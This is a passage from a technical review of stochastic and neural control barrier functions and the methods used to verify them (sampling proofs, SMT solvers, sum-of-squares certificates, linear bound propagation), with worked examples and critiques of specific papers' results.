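| Linear, 2 variables | 100 | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| Linear with obstacle, 2 variables | 81 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Linear with obstacle, 2 variables | 100 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| Room temperatures, 3 variables | 900 | 0.95 | 497 |
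| Wheeled robot, 4 variables | 1,800 | 0.82 | 2,790 |
| Wheeled robot, 4 variables | 2,400 | 0.95 | 3,946 |

Most of the improvement from 81 to 100 cells comes from a smaller β, which is multiplied by the horizon of 50 in the bound. In the first system, β fell from 0.0042 to 0.00036, which alone raised the bound by 0.19. The room-temperature bound is 0.946 before rounding, just short of the target, and was zero without a controller.

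In 500 simulated runs of each system, the only failures were six collisions with the obstacle. The safety rate was about 99%, above the guaranteed 96%. But the amount of computation grows quickly. The linear program has about 3K² variables, or 17 million for the largest wheeled-robot case, and even a system with four state variables took more than an hour.

### Bounding a probability instead of an expectation

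An expectation is an indirect way to control risk, because one average can describe very different distributions. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, put the probability itself into the condition. Their function is the safe-set function h, so correctness holds automatically. Feasibility requires that, for a fixed γ between 0 and 1, every safe state have a control with

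P(h(x′) ≥ γh(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

If the system is safe now, h(x) is non-negative, so the event in the brackets implies that the next state is safe too. Each step therefore keeps the system safe with probability at least 1 − δ, given that all earlier steps did, so the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least (1 − δ)^N.

Unlike the earlier bounds, this one is the same for every safe starting state, including those on the edge, and the controller may need a lot of force to achieve it. Suppose the stick in the balancing example has to stay within |x| ≤ 0.9 for 50 steps with probability 0.9. Then δ must be about 0.0021. The noise in one step has a standard deviation of 0.042, so at x = 0.9 the controller has to move the average position inwards by 0.12 in one step, which takes a control of about −7. With |u| ≤ 1, a state on the edge leaves the safe set in one step with probability 0.48, and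 the guarantee over 50 steps is practically zero. Shorter steps make this worse, since the noise shrinks only with the square root of the step length.

Checking the condition exactly requires the distribution of the noise, so Mestres and colleagues derive four tests that need less:

- The Markov test uses the mean of h(x′) − γh(x) and an upper bound on it.
- The Cantelli test uses the mean and the variance. For δ = 0.1 the mean must be at least three standard deviations above zero, whereas 1.28 would do if the distribution were known to be Gaussian.
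- The Hoeffding test estimates the mean from recorded disturbances and adds a margin for error.
- The scenario test requires h(x′) ≥ γh(x) for every recorded disturbance.

The last two depend on which disturbances happened to be recorded, so their guarantees hold only with a stated confidence.

The researchers simulated a four-legged robot walking down a corridor one metre wide, with random sideways disturbances of standard deviation σ. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, the theorem guarantees a safety probability of only 0.12, which allows a failure probability of up to 0.88. All four filters failed far less often than that, partly because the tests rely on few assumptions about the noise.

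The tests became infeasible, meaning that no control passed, at different noise levels: σ = 0.16 for the Cantelli test, 0.13 for the Hoeffding test and 0.21 for the scenario test. A filter based on an expectation stayed feasible until σ = 0.25 but did not meet the safety target. The reported limit for the Markov test, 0.03, is probably a mistake. On the centre line, the test requires 0.2475 − σ² ≥ 0.225, which holds up to σ = 0.15. Using σ in place of σ² would give a limit of 0.0225, close to the reported value.

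They also tested the Hoeffding filter on a real robot crossing a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates, using disturbances from 5,000 recorded steps. The robot stayed within bounds in four of five runs. It consistently slid out without a filter or with one that ignored the noise. This shows that modelling the noise helped, but five runs are far too few to test a probability.

### What current software certifies

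The available tools mostly check whether a given controller satisfies the inequality, rather than whether some control does. *StochasticBarrier.jl* handles systems with additive Gaussian noise and no control input. Its developers tested it on more than 30 cases with one to six state variables and a horizon of 10 steps. For sum-of-squares functions, it was between 5 and 1,000 times faster than PRoTECT, an earlier tool, and could use polynomials up to degree 30. Piecewise-constant functions usually gave better bounds than polynomials, and for a wheeled robot with four state variables, they gave a useful bound where polynomials gave none.

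*LUCID* estimates the expectation in the fourth condition from observed transitions, so it doesn't need a model. It searches for S among sums of sines and cosines. It certified a safety probability of 0.93 over 15 steps for the system x′ = 0.5x + w, and probabilities of 0.63 and 0.52 over 5 steps for two nonlinear systems with two state variables. For a car that a neural network steers past another vehicle, it certified 0.54 after 94 minutes of computation.

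Simulations from selected starting states put the actual probabilities between about 0.95 and 1, so the harder bounds are very loose. Casablanca and colleagues certify the nonlinear benchmarks only for the behaviour estimated from the samples. A guarantee for the true system would need a margin for estimation error, which would lower the bounds further.

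## Proving validity from finitely many samples

A neural barrier function can meet its conditions at every training sample and still fail between the samples. We can rule this out if we know how fast the conditions change between states, because an inequality that holds with a margin at a sample also holds at every state close enough to it. Tayal, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment*, build this argument into training, so that a network needs no separate verification if training succeeds. They note that Anand and Zamani had already used the idea for discrete-time systems without noise, where it is enough to limit how fast the network's output changes. In continuous time with noise, the barrier condition also contains the network's first and second derivatives, so these need limits too.

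### The margin condition

The method writes the conditions as three functions that must never be positive:

- q₁(x) = −B(x), at every initial state
- q₂(x) = B(x) + δ, at every unsafe state, for a small δ > 0
- q₃(x) = −(AB(x) + α(B(x))), with the control u(x) chosen by a controller

If q₁ ≤ 0, D contains the initial states. If q₂ ≤ 0, B is correct. If q₃ ≤ 0 and u(x) is always an allowed control, B is feasible.

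The solution of the robust program is the smallest number ψ that is at least as large as q₁, q₂ and q₃ at every state where they apply. B is valid if this number is zero or less. The robust program has infinitely many constraints, so the sampled program keeps only those at N chosen states. For a fixed B and controller, its solution ψ* is the largest sampled value.

Suppose that every state lies within a distance ε of a sample, and that each q is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. For any state x and its nearest sample xᵢ,

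q(x) ≤ q(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ψ* + Lε

Therefore, if Lε + ψ* ≤ 0, all three conditions hold at every state. The proof involves no probability, so B is valid with certainty if the samples cover the sets and L is correct. The 2024 paper also concludes that the safety filter makes the system safe. That conclusion is too strong for a noisy system, and the 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues aims for a probability of safety instead.

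In the balancing example with k = 1 and |u| ≤ 1, take the controller u = −x/0.9, which reaches the control limit at the edge of D. Then q₃ = 0.778x² − 0.72, and its largest value on D is −0.09, at the edge. Let the initial states be |x| ≤ 0.5, model the system up to |x| = 1.2, and set δ = 0.01. The largest values of q₁ and q₂ are then −0.56 and −0.18, and no slope exceeds 2.4. The margin condition allows ε = 0.09/2.4 = 0.0375, so 25 evenly spaced samples from −0.9 to 0.9 are enough to prove the barrier condition on all of D.

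If the control limit is 0.95, B is still valid, but at the edge the best control satisfies the barrier condition with no margin to cover the gaps between samples. Adding samples does not create a margin, so the method is suited to functions that already satisfy the condition with some margin.

Rescaling B does not help when α(B) = kB, because dividing B and δ by 100 divides both L and ψ* by 100 and leaves the required ε unchanged.

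### Covering each set

Both papers define q₁ and q₂ on the whole state space by multiplying them by indicator functions, which are 1 on the relevant set and 0 elsewhere. The proof then fails because the products jump at the edges of the sets. In the balancing example, q₁ jumps from −0.56 to 0 at |x| = 0.5, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

The fix is to define each function only on its own set, as above, and to cover each set separately. Every unsafe state then needs an unsafe sample within ε, which an ordinary grid over the state space may not provide. If the grid spacing is 0.007, a post 0.004 wide can fall between the grid lines, so that q₂ is never evaluated on it.

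The set for q₃ differs between the papers. Tayal and colleagues require the barrier condition on the whole modelled region, unsafe states included. This causes trouble when D surrounds an obstacle, because B can then have a minimum inside the obstacle. As at a peak, the control has no effect there, and the condition becomes

½ tr(VᵀHV) ≥ k|B|

Without noise the left side is zero, so the condition fails. With noise, B has to curve upwards sharply enough at its lowest point.

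Zhang and colleagues require the condition only on D, which removes this problem. But D changes during training, and the sample nearest to a state just inside D may lie just outside it. We can fix this by checking q₃ at every sample with B(xᵢ) ≥ −L_B·ε, where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B. Every state in D then has a checked sample within ε.

The controller also has to be Lipschitz continuous, since q₃ contains u(x). Zhang and colleagues assume this, but during training u comes from the safety filter, whose output can be discontinuous. Proving feasibility doesn't require this assumption. If the control uᵢ works at a sample with enough margin, the same uᵢ also works at every state within ε of it. L then has to account only for changes in x with the control held fixed.

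### Limiting L during training

For q₁ and q₂ the constant is L_B. For q₃, write F = f + gu for the drift, L_F for its Lipschitz constant and F_max for its greatest length. Let L_∇ and L_tr be the Lipschitz constants of the gradient of B and of tr(VᵀHV). The product rule gives, for α(B) = kB,

L₃ = kL_B + L_B·L_F + L_∇·F_max + ½L_tr

Both papers instead use L_B + L_∇·L_x + L_tr, without explaining L_x. Their formula has only one of the two product-rule terms. It also omits the factor ½, and this omission partly offsets the missing term.

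To limit L_B, the method uses a matrix test from earlier work on robust networks. Let the network be B(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + w₀), with one hidden layer and an activation function φ whose slope lies between 0 and 1. Let Λ be a diagonal matrix of non-negative weights, one per neuron. The network has Lipschitz constant L if some Λ makes this matrix positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues:

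| | | |
|---|---|---|
| L²I | −W₁ᵀΛ | 0 |
| −ΛW₁ | 2Λ | −W₂ᵀ |
| 0 | −W₂ | I |

To see why, compare two inputs that differ by Δx. If a neuron's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δφ between 0 and Δz, so Δφ(Δz − Δφ) is never negative. The matrix condition implies

L²‖Δx‖² − (ΔB)² ≥ 2 Σ Λᵢ Δφᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≥ 0

and therefore |ΔB| ≤ L‖Δx‖.

The same test works for the derivatives of a network with one hidden layer, because each derivative is also a network with one hidden layer. The gradient has activation φ′ and output weights W₁ᵀdiag(W₂). The curvature term tr(VᵀHV) has activation φ″, and neuron i has output weight (W₂)ᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ²(W₁)ᵢⱼ². The test requires bounds on the slopes of φ′ and φ″. For softplus, the function log(1 + eᶻ) used in the 2024 experiments, the slope of φ′ lies between 0 and 0.25, and the slope of φ″ lies between −0.097 and 0.097.

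With two hidden layers, the gradient contains products of activations from different layers, so the gradient is no longer an ordinary feedforward network. The test therefore does not apply.

The formula for the curvature term also assumes that V is diagonal, meaning that each noise source affects one state variable. This restriction seems unnecessary, because for any constant V we can replace the sum with ‖Vᵀwᵢ‖², where wᵢ is the vector of neuron i's input weights, and the term is still a one-layer network. Noise that varies with the state would be an obstacle, because the output weights would then vary too.

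Training starts by fixing ε and the three Lipschitz limits. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a control at each sample with the safety filter.
2. Adjust the network to reduce the amount by which any sampled q exceeds ψ.
3. Adjust the network and the weights Λ to reduce a penalty of −log det M for each of the three matrices M.
4. Lower ψ if Lε + ψ is positive.

Training succeeds when every violation is zero and the total matrix penalty is zero or less. If it never gets there, we learn nothing about whether a valid function exists. (The loss printed in the 2025 paper has the wrong signs on the control and noise terms. The definition of q₃ has the right ones.)

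The penalty grows without limit as a matrix approaches the edge of the positive definite set, so small enough training steps keep the matrix inside, but larger steps can jump across the edge. A total penalty of zero or less does not prove that the matrices are positive semidefinite, although both papers treat it as proof. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries −1 and −2 has determinant 2, so its penalty is negative even though both eigenvalues are negative. Computing the eigenvalues after training would show whether the matrices are positive semidefinite. This would take little computation for two state variables and 20 neurons, since the matrices have only 23 or 24 rows.

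### The number of samples

Suppose that L = 10 and the worst sampled value is −0.05. Then ε can be at most 0.005. In n dimensions, a grid covers every state to within ε if its spacing is 2ε/√n, because the centre of a grid cell is then exactly ε from the corners. For the box from −1 to 1 in every variable, this gives:

| State variables | Grid spacing | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0071 | 80,000 |
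| 3 | 0.0058 | 42 million |
| 4 | 0.0050 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 0.0041 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

Doubling the margin or halving L divides the required number of samples by 2ⁿ, but a robot arm with a dozen state variables would still need too many to be practical.

Random samples are worse than a grid because they leave gaps. To guarantee coverage, we could divide the square into cells with diagonal ε and draw samples until every cell contains one. For two variables, this requires 320,000 cells and an average of about 4.2 million draws.

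Zhang and colleagues say the method's main limits are dense sampling and the single hidden layer. As an alternative, they train deeper networks and use a solver to search for counterexamples.

### The 2024 experiments

Tayal and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle avoiding a pedestrian. Both networks had one hidden layer of 20 softplus neurons, the noise had strength 0.1 in every state variable, and k was 1. The last row gives the size of a grid that would achieve the stated ε.

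| | Pendulum | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 3 |
| ε | 0.00016 | 0.01 |
| L | 2.4 | 4 |
| Lε | 0.000384 | 0.04 |
| ψ* | −0.00042 | −0.04002 |
| Grid samples | 48 million | 42 million |

Both cases satisfy Lε + ψ* ≤ 0 with the stated L.

The pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity, each modelled from −π/4 to π/4. Both start within π/15 of zero, and a state is unsafe if either is more than π/6 from zero. The enforced limits were L_B = 0.01, L_∇ = 0.4 and L_tr = 2. With these limits, the full formula for L₃ stays within what the margin allows as long as the norm of the drift F never exceeds about 4. Without control, the norm is at most about 1.05, so this result looks sound for moderate controls, provided that the matrices pass the eigenvalue check.

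The limit on the curvature term accounts for 2 of the 2.4, and it seems looser than necessary. If training could meet a limit of 0.02 with the same margin, the grid could be 5.6 times coarser and need about 31 times fewer samples.

The vehicle drives at speed 1 and controls only its turning rate, u. Its two position coordinates and its heading each range from −2 to 2, and the pedestrian occupies a square of half-width 0.2 at the centre. The three Lipschitz limits are 1, except L_tr, which is 2. The full formula gives L₃ = 3 + √(1 + u²), which equals 4 only if the vehicle never turns. The reported margin covers turning rates up to about 0.06, which gives a turning circle of radius 16 in a box 4 units wide. The check therefore does not prove the result unless the trained network is flatter than its limits require. Allowing turning rates up to 1 would require ε of about 0.009 and a third more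 samples, if training reached the same ψ*.

The minimum of B causes a second problem. B is at most −0.04 at the unsafe states, and the limit on the gradient means the noise term can add at most 0.015. The barrier condition therefore fails at any minimum inside the modelled region. The condition can hold everywhere only if the minimum lies at a heading of exactly 2 or −2 radians, where the model stops but a real vehicle can keep turning. The initial set also includes the outer edge of the box, so the vehicle can leave the modelled region while B is still positive.

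In simulation, the filter steered the vehicle around the pedestrian from starting distances of 6, 8 and 12 metres. If the box is measured in metres, all three starts lie outside it. D covered 77.6% of the state space, compared with 11.8% for an earlier training method. The initial set alone makes up 43.75% of the space, so the earlier method's D cannot contain it. The two functions therefore did not meet the same requirements.

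Even where the proof is sound, the guaranteed probability of safety with k = 1 is less than 0.007 after five time units. The simulated pendulum stayed in the safe set in every run shown, so its actual probability of safety is presumably much higher.

### Guarantees that hold with a confidence level

Tayal and colleagues know the system's equations, so each sample is a state at which they evaluate a formula. Other methods use only recorded behaviour of an unknown system, so they must also account for the possibility that the data are misleading. Samari and colleagues divide the guarantees in this field into those that are statistical, those based on Lipschitz constants, and those that use known structure, such as monotonicity.

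In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Taheri combines the statistical and Lipschitz approaches for discrete-time systems. S must be at most γ on initial states and at least λ on unsafe ones, instead of η and 1, and must not rise on average. These conditions guarantee safety with probability at least 1 − γ/λ. They involve no derivatives of S, so the network can be deep. A Lipschitz argument covers the states between samples, and an average over N̂ recorded disturbances replaces the unknown expectation at each sampled state.

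By Chebyshev's inequality, this average is within δ of the true expectation with probability at least 1 − β, where β = M/(N̂δ²) and M bounds the variance. The training therefore adds δ to the estimate, and the final guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β. The safety claim could be wrong if the recorded disturbances were unrepresentative, a risk that the margin condition with known equations avoids.

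For a pendulum with a barrier network of five hidden layers, Taheri reports a safety probability of at least 0.96 with 99.76% confidence, although the stated β of 0.001 would give 99.9%. More seriously, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a bad estimate at only one state at a time. The stated ε of 0.00157 requires about 500,000 sampled states. With a 0.001 chance of a bad estimate at each, up to 500 estimates could be bad on average, so the confidence that all are good is much lower than reported.

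The margin is also impossible to achieve with the reported numbers. With δ = 2, the average of S must fall by more than 2 in one step from every safe state, but S is at most 1 on the initial states and cannot be negative. More generally, a non-negative function cannot fall by a fixed amount on average from the states where it is lowest. Letting S rise slightly at each step, as the additive bound does, would allow a margin but lower the guaranteed probability.

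## Checking validity with solvers and counterexamples

The sampling proof requires dense samples and a network with a single hidden layer. Counterexample-guided synthesis instead searches for a state that violates one of the conditions, adds it to the training data and retrains the network. Zhang and colleagues apply it to smooth networks with any number of hidden layers, without requiring Lipschitz limits or a diagonal V. They describe their check for stochastic neural barrier functions as the first that nonlinear programming or a satisfiability solver can carry out.

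### The two loops

The data set starts as a uniform sample of the modelled region. The inner loop trains the network to minimize a weighted sum of two losses over this data.

- The correctness loss adds max(0, ε − B) at each initial state and max(0, B + ε) at each unsafe state, where ε is a small positive number.
- The feasibility loss uses the safety filter. At each sample, the filter may violate the barrier inequality by some slack, at a large penalty. The loss is ‖u − u_ref‖² plus the slack.

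The outer loop searches the continuous state space for a state that violates correctness or feasibility. If it finds one, it adds the state to the data and the inner loop runs again. Otherwise, the procedure stops.

The margin ε is needed for progress. Suppose training on the balancing example has produced B = r² − x² with r = 1.1. The correctness search returns x = 1.1, where B = 0. Without ε, the penalty there is already zero, so training leaves B unchanged and the next search returns the same state. With ε = 0.01, training must lower r² by at least 0.01 each round, so B becomes correct within 21 rounds.

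The feasibility loss is positive whenever the filter corrects the reference controller, even if B is valid, so a positive loss does not indicate a violation. The correction term also affects which function training finds. In the balancing example with k = 1, the filter at x = 0.5 allows controls up to r² − 0.84. A larger r therefore reduces the corrections to a controller that pushes to the right, so training enlarges D until the correctness loss prevents further growth. This counteracts the shrinking of D towards the empty set that can occur when training penalizes only violations.

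### What the procedure proves when it stops

If both searches cover all of D and find no violation, B is correct and feasible. The proof does not depend on how training went, because the final search checks the finished network.

The result needs two further checks before it is useful. The first is that D contains the initial states, since an empty D passes both searches. The training loss covers only sampled initial states, so proving this requires a third search, for the minimum of B over the whole initial set.

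The guaranteed probability of safety is (b/c)e^(−kT), where b is the smallest value of B on the initial set and c is its largest value on D. Sampling can only overestimate b and underestimate c, and both errors inflate the guarantee. A solver that computes a guaranteed lower bound on b and upper bound on c avoids this.

### Why the procedure may never stop

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods of this kind are not guaranteed to eliminate all counterexamples. One reason is that training may make the wrong change in response to a counterexample.

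Suppose the control limit in the balancing example is 0.8, k is 1 and the initial states are |x| ≤ 0.5. Every r from 0.5 to about 0.739 gives a valid B. If training starts at r = 0.9, the search returns the edge state x = 0.9, where even the best control misses the barrier condition by 0.27. At this fixed state, the shortfall is 1.08 − r², so gradient descent reduces it by raising r. The shortfall reaches zero at r ≈ 1.04, but B is incorrect for that r. Training should instead lower r, which shrinks D, until D no longer contains x = 0.9.

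The loss makes this worse because it applies to every sample, including those outside D. Even at r = 0.7, where B is valid, the old counterexample x = 0.9 has a shortfall of 0.59 and pulls r upwards. Restricting the loss to samples inside D would remove this pull. Lowering B at infeasible states would shrink D directly, but could shrink it too far.

The procedure does stop under stronger assumptions. Suppose that every round of training satisfies the conditions at all the data with margin m, and that the functions in the conditions always have Lipschitz constants of at most L. Each new counterexample must then be more than m/L away from every earlier one, so a bounded region can contain only finitely many of them. For the square [−1, 1]², with m = 0.05 and L = 10, there can be fewer than 190,000. The grid in the sampling proof needed 80,000 samples for the same margin and constant, so the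 loop saves no work in the worst case. It saves work only if training on a few well-chosen counterexamples fixes most of the violations.

The network may also be too small to represent any valid function for the chosen k, so a run that never terminates does not show that the system is unsafe. Even when the theorem in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* guarantees that a suitable smooth function exists, it does not give the network size needed to represent one.

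### The feasibility search as a nonlinear program

A state is infeasible if every allowed control violates the barrier condition. This makes the search awkward, because a solver looking for such a state would have to check infinitely many controls at each candidate. The multipliers z from Farkas' lemma remove the difficulty, since a single list z is enough to show that no control works. The search then becomes one minimization over states and multipliers together:

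minimize bᵀz + ξ(x) over x and z, subject to B(x) ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 and Aᵀz = λ(x)ᵀ

A negative value at any point that meets the constraints means x is a counterexample. If the minimum is zero or more, B is feasible. The program is linear in z, but B, λ and ξ contain the network and its derivatives, so the program is generally nonconvex in x. An ordinary optimizer can find counterexamples quickly, but if it finds none, it may have stopped at a local minimum.

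If each control has its own limit, z drops out and the solver searches over x alone. For the balancing example with k = 1 and |u| ≤ 1, it has to decide whether any x satisfies

0.81 − x² ≥ 0 and 2|x| + 0.72 − 3x² < 0

### How dReal decides

A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver checks whether any values satisfy a logical combination of conditions, which here are equations and inequalities over real numbers. Zhang and colleagues propose using SMT solvers for both searches and mention dReal, which handles polynomials and functions such as sine and tanh.

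dReal works with boxes, meaning a range of values for each variable. It uses interval arithmetic to bound every expression over a whole box. If the bounds show that some condition fails everywhere in the box, it discards the box. It also trims parts of boxes that cannot contain a solution, and splits the boxes that remain.

In the example, take x ≥ 0 by symmetry. The condition on B trims the range to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9. Over the whole of this range, 2x is at least 0 and −3x² is at least −2.43, so simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.71 on the second expression. This is far below its true minimum of 0.09, because the calculation combines the smallest 2x with the largest x², as if x could take two values at once. Repeated halving fixes this, and six intervals are enough:

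| Range of x | Lower bound on 2x + 0.72 − 3x² |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 to 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 0.675 to 0.7875 | 0.21 |
| 0.7875 to 0.84375 | 0.16 |
| 0.84375 to 0.871875 | 0.13 |
| 0.871875 to 0.9 | 0.03 |

Every bound is positive, so no counterexample exists. The intervals are narrow only near the edge, where the margin is small, while the sampling proof must use the same spacing everywhere.

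The method also finds violations in very small regions, such as the narrow infeasible strip at the centre of D when k = 0.1, because it cannot discard a box that contains a violation.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. In the example, twelve intervals cover both halves of D. If every state variable needed twelve, six variables would need about 3 million boxes. Large networks require more computation because the overestimation that affected 2x − 3x² recurs at every layer. Zhang and colleagues note that solvers such as dReal can typically handle only low-dimensional systems or small networks.

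### What the tolerance means for the guarantee

Some boxes can never be settled by splitting, for example if the smallest value of an expression is exactly zero. dReal therefore uses a tolerance δ, a small positive number that the user chooses, and gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the original conditions have no solution. This is a proof, and the tolerance does not weaken it.
- "δ-sat" means that the conditions have a solution if we relax each of them by δ. The original conditions may or may not have one.

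When the conditions describe a counterexample, the tolerance can therefore lead the solver to report a counterexample that doesn't exist, but never to give a false proof of validity. The table shows the possible answers for the balancing example with δ = 0.001. The margin is the smallest value of the feasibility expression over D.

| Control limit | Margin | Answer | Is B feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
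| 1 | 0.09 | unsat | yes |
| 0.9505 | 0.0009 | possibly δ-sat | yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | possibly δ-sat | yes |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | δ-sat | no |

After a δ-sat answer, we can evaluate the original conditions at the state the solver returned. If the state violates the barrier condition, it is a counterexample. If not, we can reduce δ and try again. A smaller δ would settle the case with limit 0.9505, but with limit 0.95 the relaxed conditions have a solution for every positive δ. The solver therefore needs some margin, as the sampling proof does.

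Unlike the sampling proof, the solver is sensitive to the scale of B. Dividing B by 100 reduces the margin for a control limit of 1 from 0.09 to 0.0009, so with δ = 0.001, a function that passed before can cause a false alarm. The tolerance should therefore be small compared with the values of B.

The tolerance also causes a problem in the feasibility program as Zhang and colleagues print it, though not in the program above. Their version does not fix y₀ at 1, so all the multipliers can be zero. The objective is then zero, which is less than δ, so the relaxed conditions have a solution for every B with a non-empty D, whether or not B is valid. The solver may therefore never return unsat.

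The formula given to the solver must also describe a violation of the conditions. If we instead fix a state and check whether a suitable control exists, δ-sat means only that some control almost satisfies the conditions, which doesn't establish whether a suitable control exists.

### Certificates for polynomial networks

If every activation function is a polynomial, the network is a polynomial too. Zhang and colleagues mention Hermite polynomial activations as an example. If the system's equations and α are also polynomial, an algebraic identity can prove that no counterexample exists, without dividing the domain into boxes.

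The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, guarantees such an identity. Consider a list of conditions that require some polynomials to be non-negative, some to be non-zero and some to be zero. The conditions have no common solution if and only if there are polynomials P, Q and R with

P + Q² + R = 0

P is a sum of products of the non-negative polynomials, each product multiplied by a sum of squares. Q is a product of powers of the non-zero polynomials, and can be the constant 1. R is a combination of the polynomials that must be zero, with arbitrary polynomial coefficients. If the identity holds, there is no common solution, because at such a point P would be at least zero, Q² would be positive and R would be zero, so their sum could not be zero. The converse, that an identity always exists when there is no solution, is harder to prove.

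For the balancing example with unlimited controls and k = 1, a counterexample would need λ = −2x = 0 and ξ = 0.72 − 3x² < 0. The identity

(−ξ) + 0.72 + 1.5x·λ = 0

rules this out, because at a counterexample the first term would be positive and the last would be zero. (Dividing by 0.72 turns the constant into Q² = 1.) With |u| ≤ 1, let F = 2x + 0.72 − 3x², the expression from the interval search. For x between 0 and 0.9,

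(−F) + 3x(0.9 − x) + 0.7(0.9 − x) + 0.09 = 0

A counterexample would make −F positive, and the other terms are never negative in this range, so the sum could not be zero. Anyone can check these identities by multiplying them out, without trusting the software that found them.

Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to the Farkas conditions, with both x and the multipliers y as variables. In their lemma, the coefficient polynomials depend only on x. An identity with these coefficients still proves feasibility, but the theorem guarantees an identity only if the coefficients may also depend on y.

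Finding the identity is a sum-of-squares problem, and its size depends on the degree of the network. Three hidden layers with cubic activations give a polynomial of degree 27, which can have 4,060 terms in three state variables, before we add the multipliers. The theorem gives no practical limit on the degrees of P and R, so a failed search at one degree does not show that a counterexample exists. Sum-of-squares solvers use floating-point numbers and usually return an identity that holds only approximately, but a strict margin, like the 0.09 above, can absorb the error.

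### The 2025 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on an inverted pendulum, the Darboux system and a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled vehicle. They report that both smooth and ReLU networks gave verifiably safe results and that D covered more of the safe region than it did with a baseline method. The baseline, a fault-tolerant stochastic neural barrier function, came from earlier work that combined several barrier functions, one for each pattern of sensor faults. It was trained without a search for counterexamples.

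This is good evidence that the loop can finish on small problems without shrinking D to almost nothing. The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret. A method designed to tolerate sensor faults must meet more requirements, which may explain part of its smaller coverage. Coverage also measures only how many starting states the guarantee includes, not how high the guaranteed probability is.

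The three systems also test different parts of the method. The standard Darboux system has no control input, so λ is zero everywhere and feasibility means ξ ≥ 0 on all of D. It tests whether the verifier can handle the noise term, but not whether it can find states where the available controls are too weak. The pendulum and the unicycle can test both. All three systems are small. The pendulum and the Darboux system have two state variables, and the usual unicycle has three.

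### Linear bounds for larger networks

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the solver with bounds that are quicker to compute. Their systems have no noise, and each control has a lower and an upper limit. The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and does the following on each one:

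1. It bounds each neuron's activation function from above and below by straight lines. Passing these lines through the layers gives linear bounds on B.
2. It writes the gradient of B as a product of one matrix per layer, by the chain rule, and computes linear bounds on this product.
3. It bounds f and g using first-order Taylor expansions with guaranteed error limits.
4. It combines these bounds into linear conditions that imply correctness and the noiseless barrier condition.

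If the linear conditions hold on every simplex, B is valid for the noiseless system. A failure on one simplex may mean only that the bounds are too loose, so the method splits that simplex and checks again.

The second step has to bound products of unknown quantities, for which the method uses McCormick relaxation. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

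The right side is linear in p and q. Upper limits on p and q give a second lower bound in the same way, and the method takes a weighted average of the two bounds.

The balancing example shows why linear bounds can be much tighter than intervals. On the range from 0 to 0.9, the curve −3x² lies above the straight line between its endpoints, −2.7x. The feasibility expression 2x + 0.72 − 3x² is therefore at least 0.72 − 0.7x, whose minimum on this range is 0.09. This single linear bound proves the inequality on the whole range, whereas simple interval arithmetic needed six pieces. The linear bound is tighter because it preserves the dependence of both terms on the same x.

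Vertovec and colleagues report that their method can verify larger networks than the leading SMT-based methods. It processes many simplices in parallel on a GPU and accepts a broad range of activation functions, whereas earlier branch-and-bound verifiers for neural barrier functions handled only ReLU networks. The method improves scaling with network size more than with the number of state variables. A standard division of an n-dimensional cube into simplices produces n! pieces (720 in six dimensions), and the number of cubes needed at a given resolution grows exponentially with n.

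### The missing noise term

The linear-bound method bounds the value and gradient of B, but not its second derivatives, which enter the condition when the system has noise. A function that passes may therefore be infeasible for the noisy system. In the balancing example with r = 0.9 and |u| ≤ 0.92, B satisfies the noiseless condition, which requires a control limit of 0.9, but not the stochastic condition, which requires 0.95. Mathiesen and colleagues had already used linear bounds for stochastic systems, but in discrete time, where the conditions contain no derivatives of the barrier function.

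Extending the method to continuous-time noise looks possible. For a smooth network, the missing term is a sum over all the neurons:

½ tr(VᵀHV) = ½ Σ Gᵢ φ″(yᵢ) ‖Vᵀ∇yᵢ‖²

yᵢ is the input to neuron i, φ is the activation function, and Gᵢ is the rate at which B changes with the neuron's output. The calculation by Vertovec and colleagues already bounds Gᵢ as it works backwards through the layers, and similar calculations could bound the other two factors. But each relaxation of a product adds error, and this term multiplies three factors, one of them a square, so the verifier would probably need many more simplices.

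A cruder approach needs only one number, M, such that the noise term is never below −M on D. We can then use a noiseless verifier to prove that some control achieves

∇B·(f + gu) + kB ≥ M

This implies the stochastic barrier condition. In the balancing example, the noise term is −0.09 at every state, so M = 0.09 and the approach adds no conservatism. For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, input weights aᵢ and output weights cᵢ, we can take M = 0.385 Σ |cᵢ| ‖Vᵀaᵢ‖², because the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value.

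The gradient is zero at the peak of B, so the left side there equals k times the maximum of B. If M is larger than this, the test fails even if the curvature at the peak is small. The approach therefore works best for networks trained to be smooth, for example by penalizing large second derivatives.

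## Barrier functions built from ReLU networks, which are not smooth

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a neuron's input z into max(z, 0). Such a network is piecewise linear on flat-sided regions of the state space, so its second derivative is zero inside each region and undefined on the creases between them. If we apply the generator formula, the noise term vanishes almost everywhere and leaves AB = ∇B·(f + gu). This is wrong because noise changes the average of B whenever the state crosses a crease.

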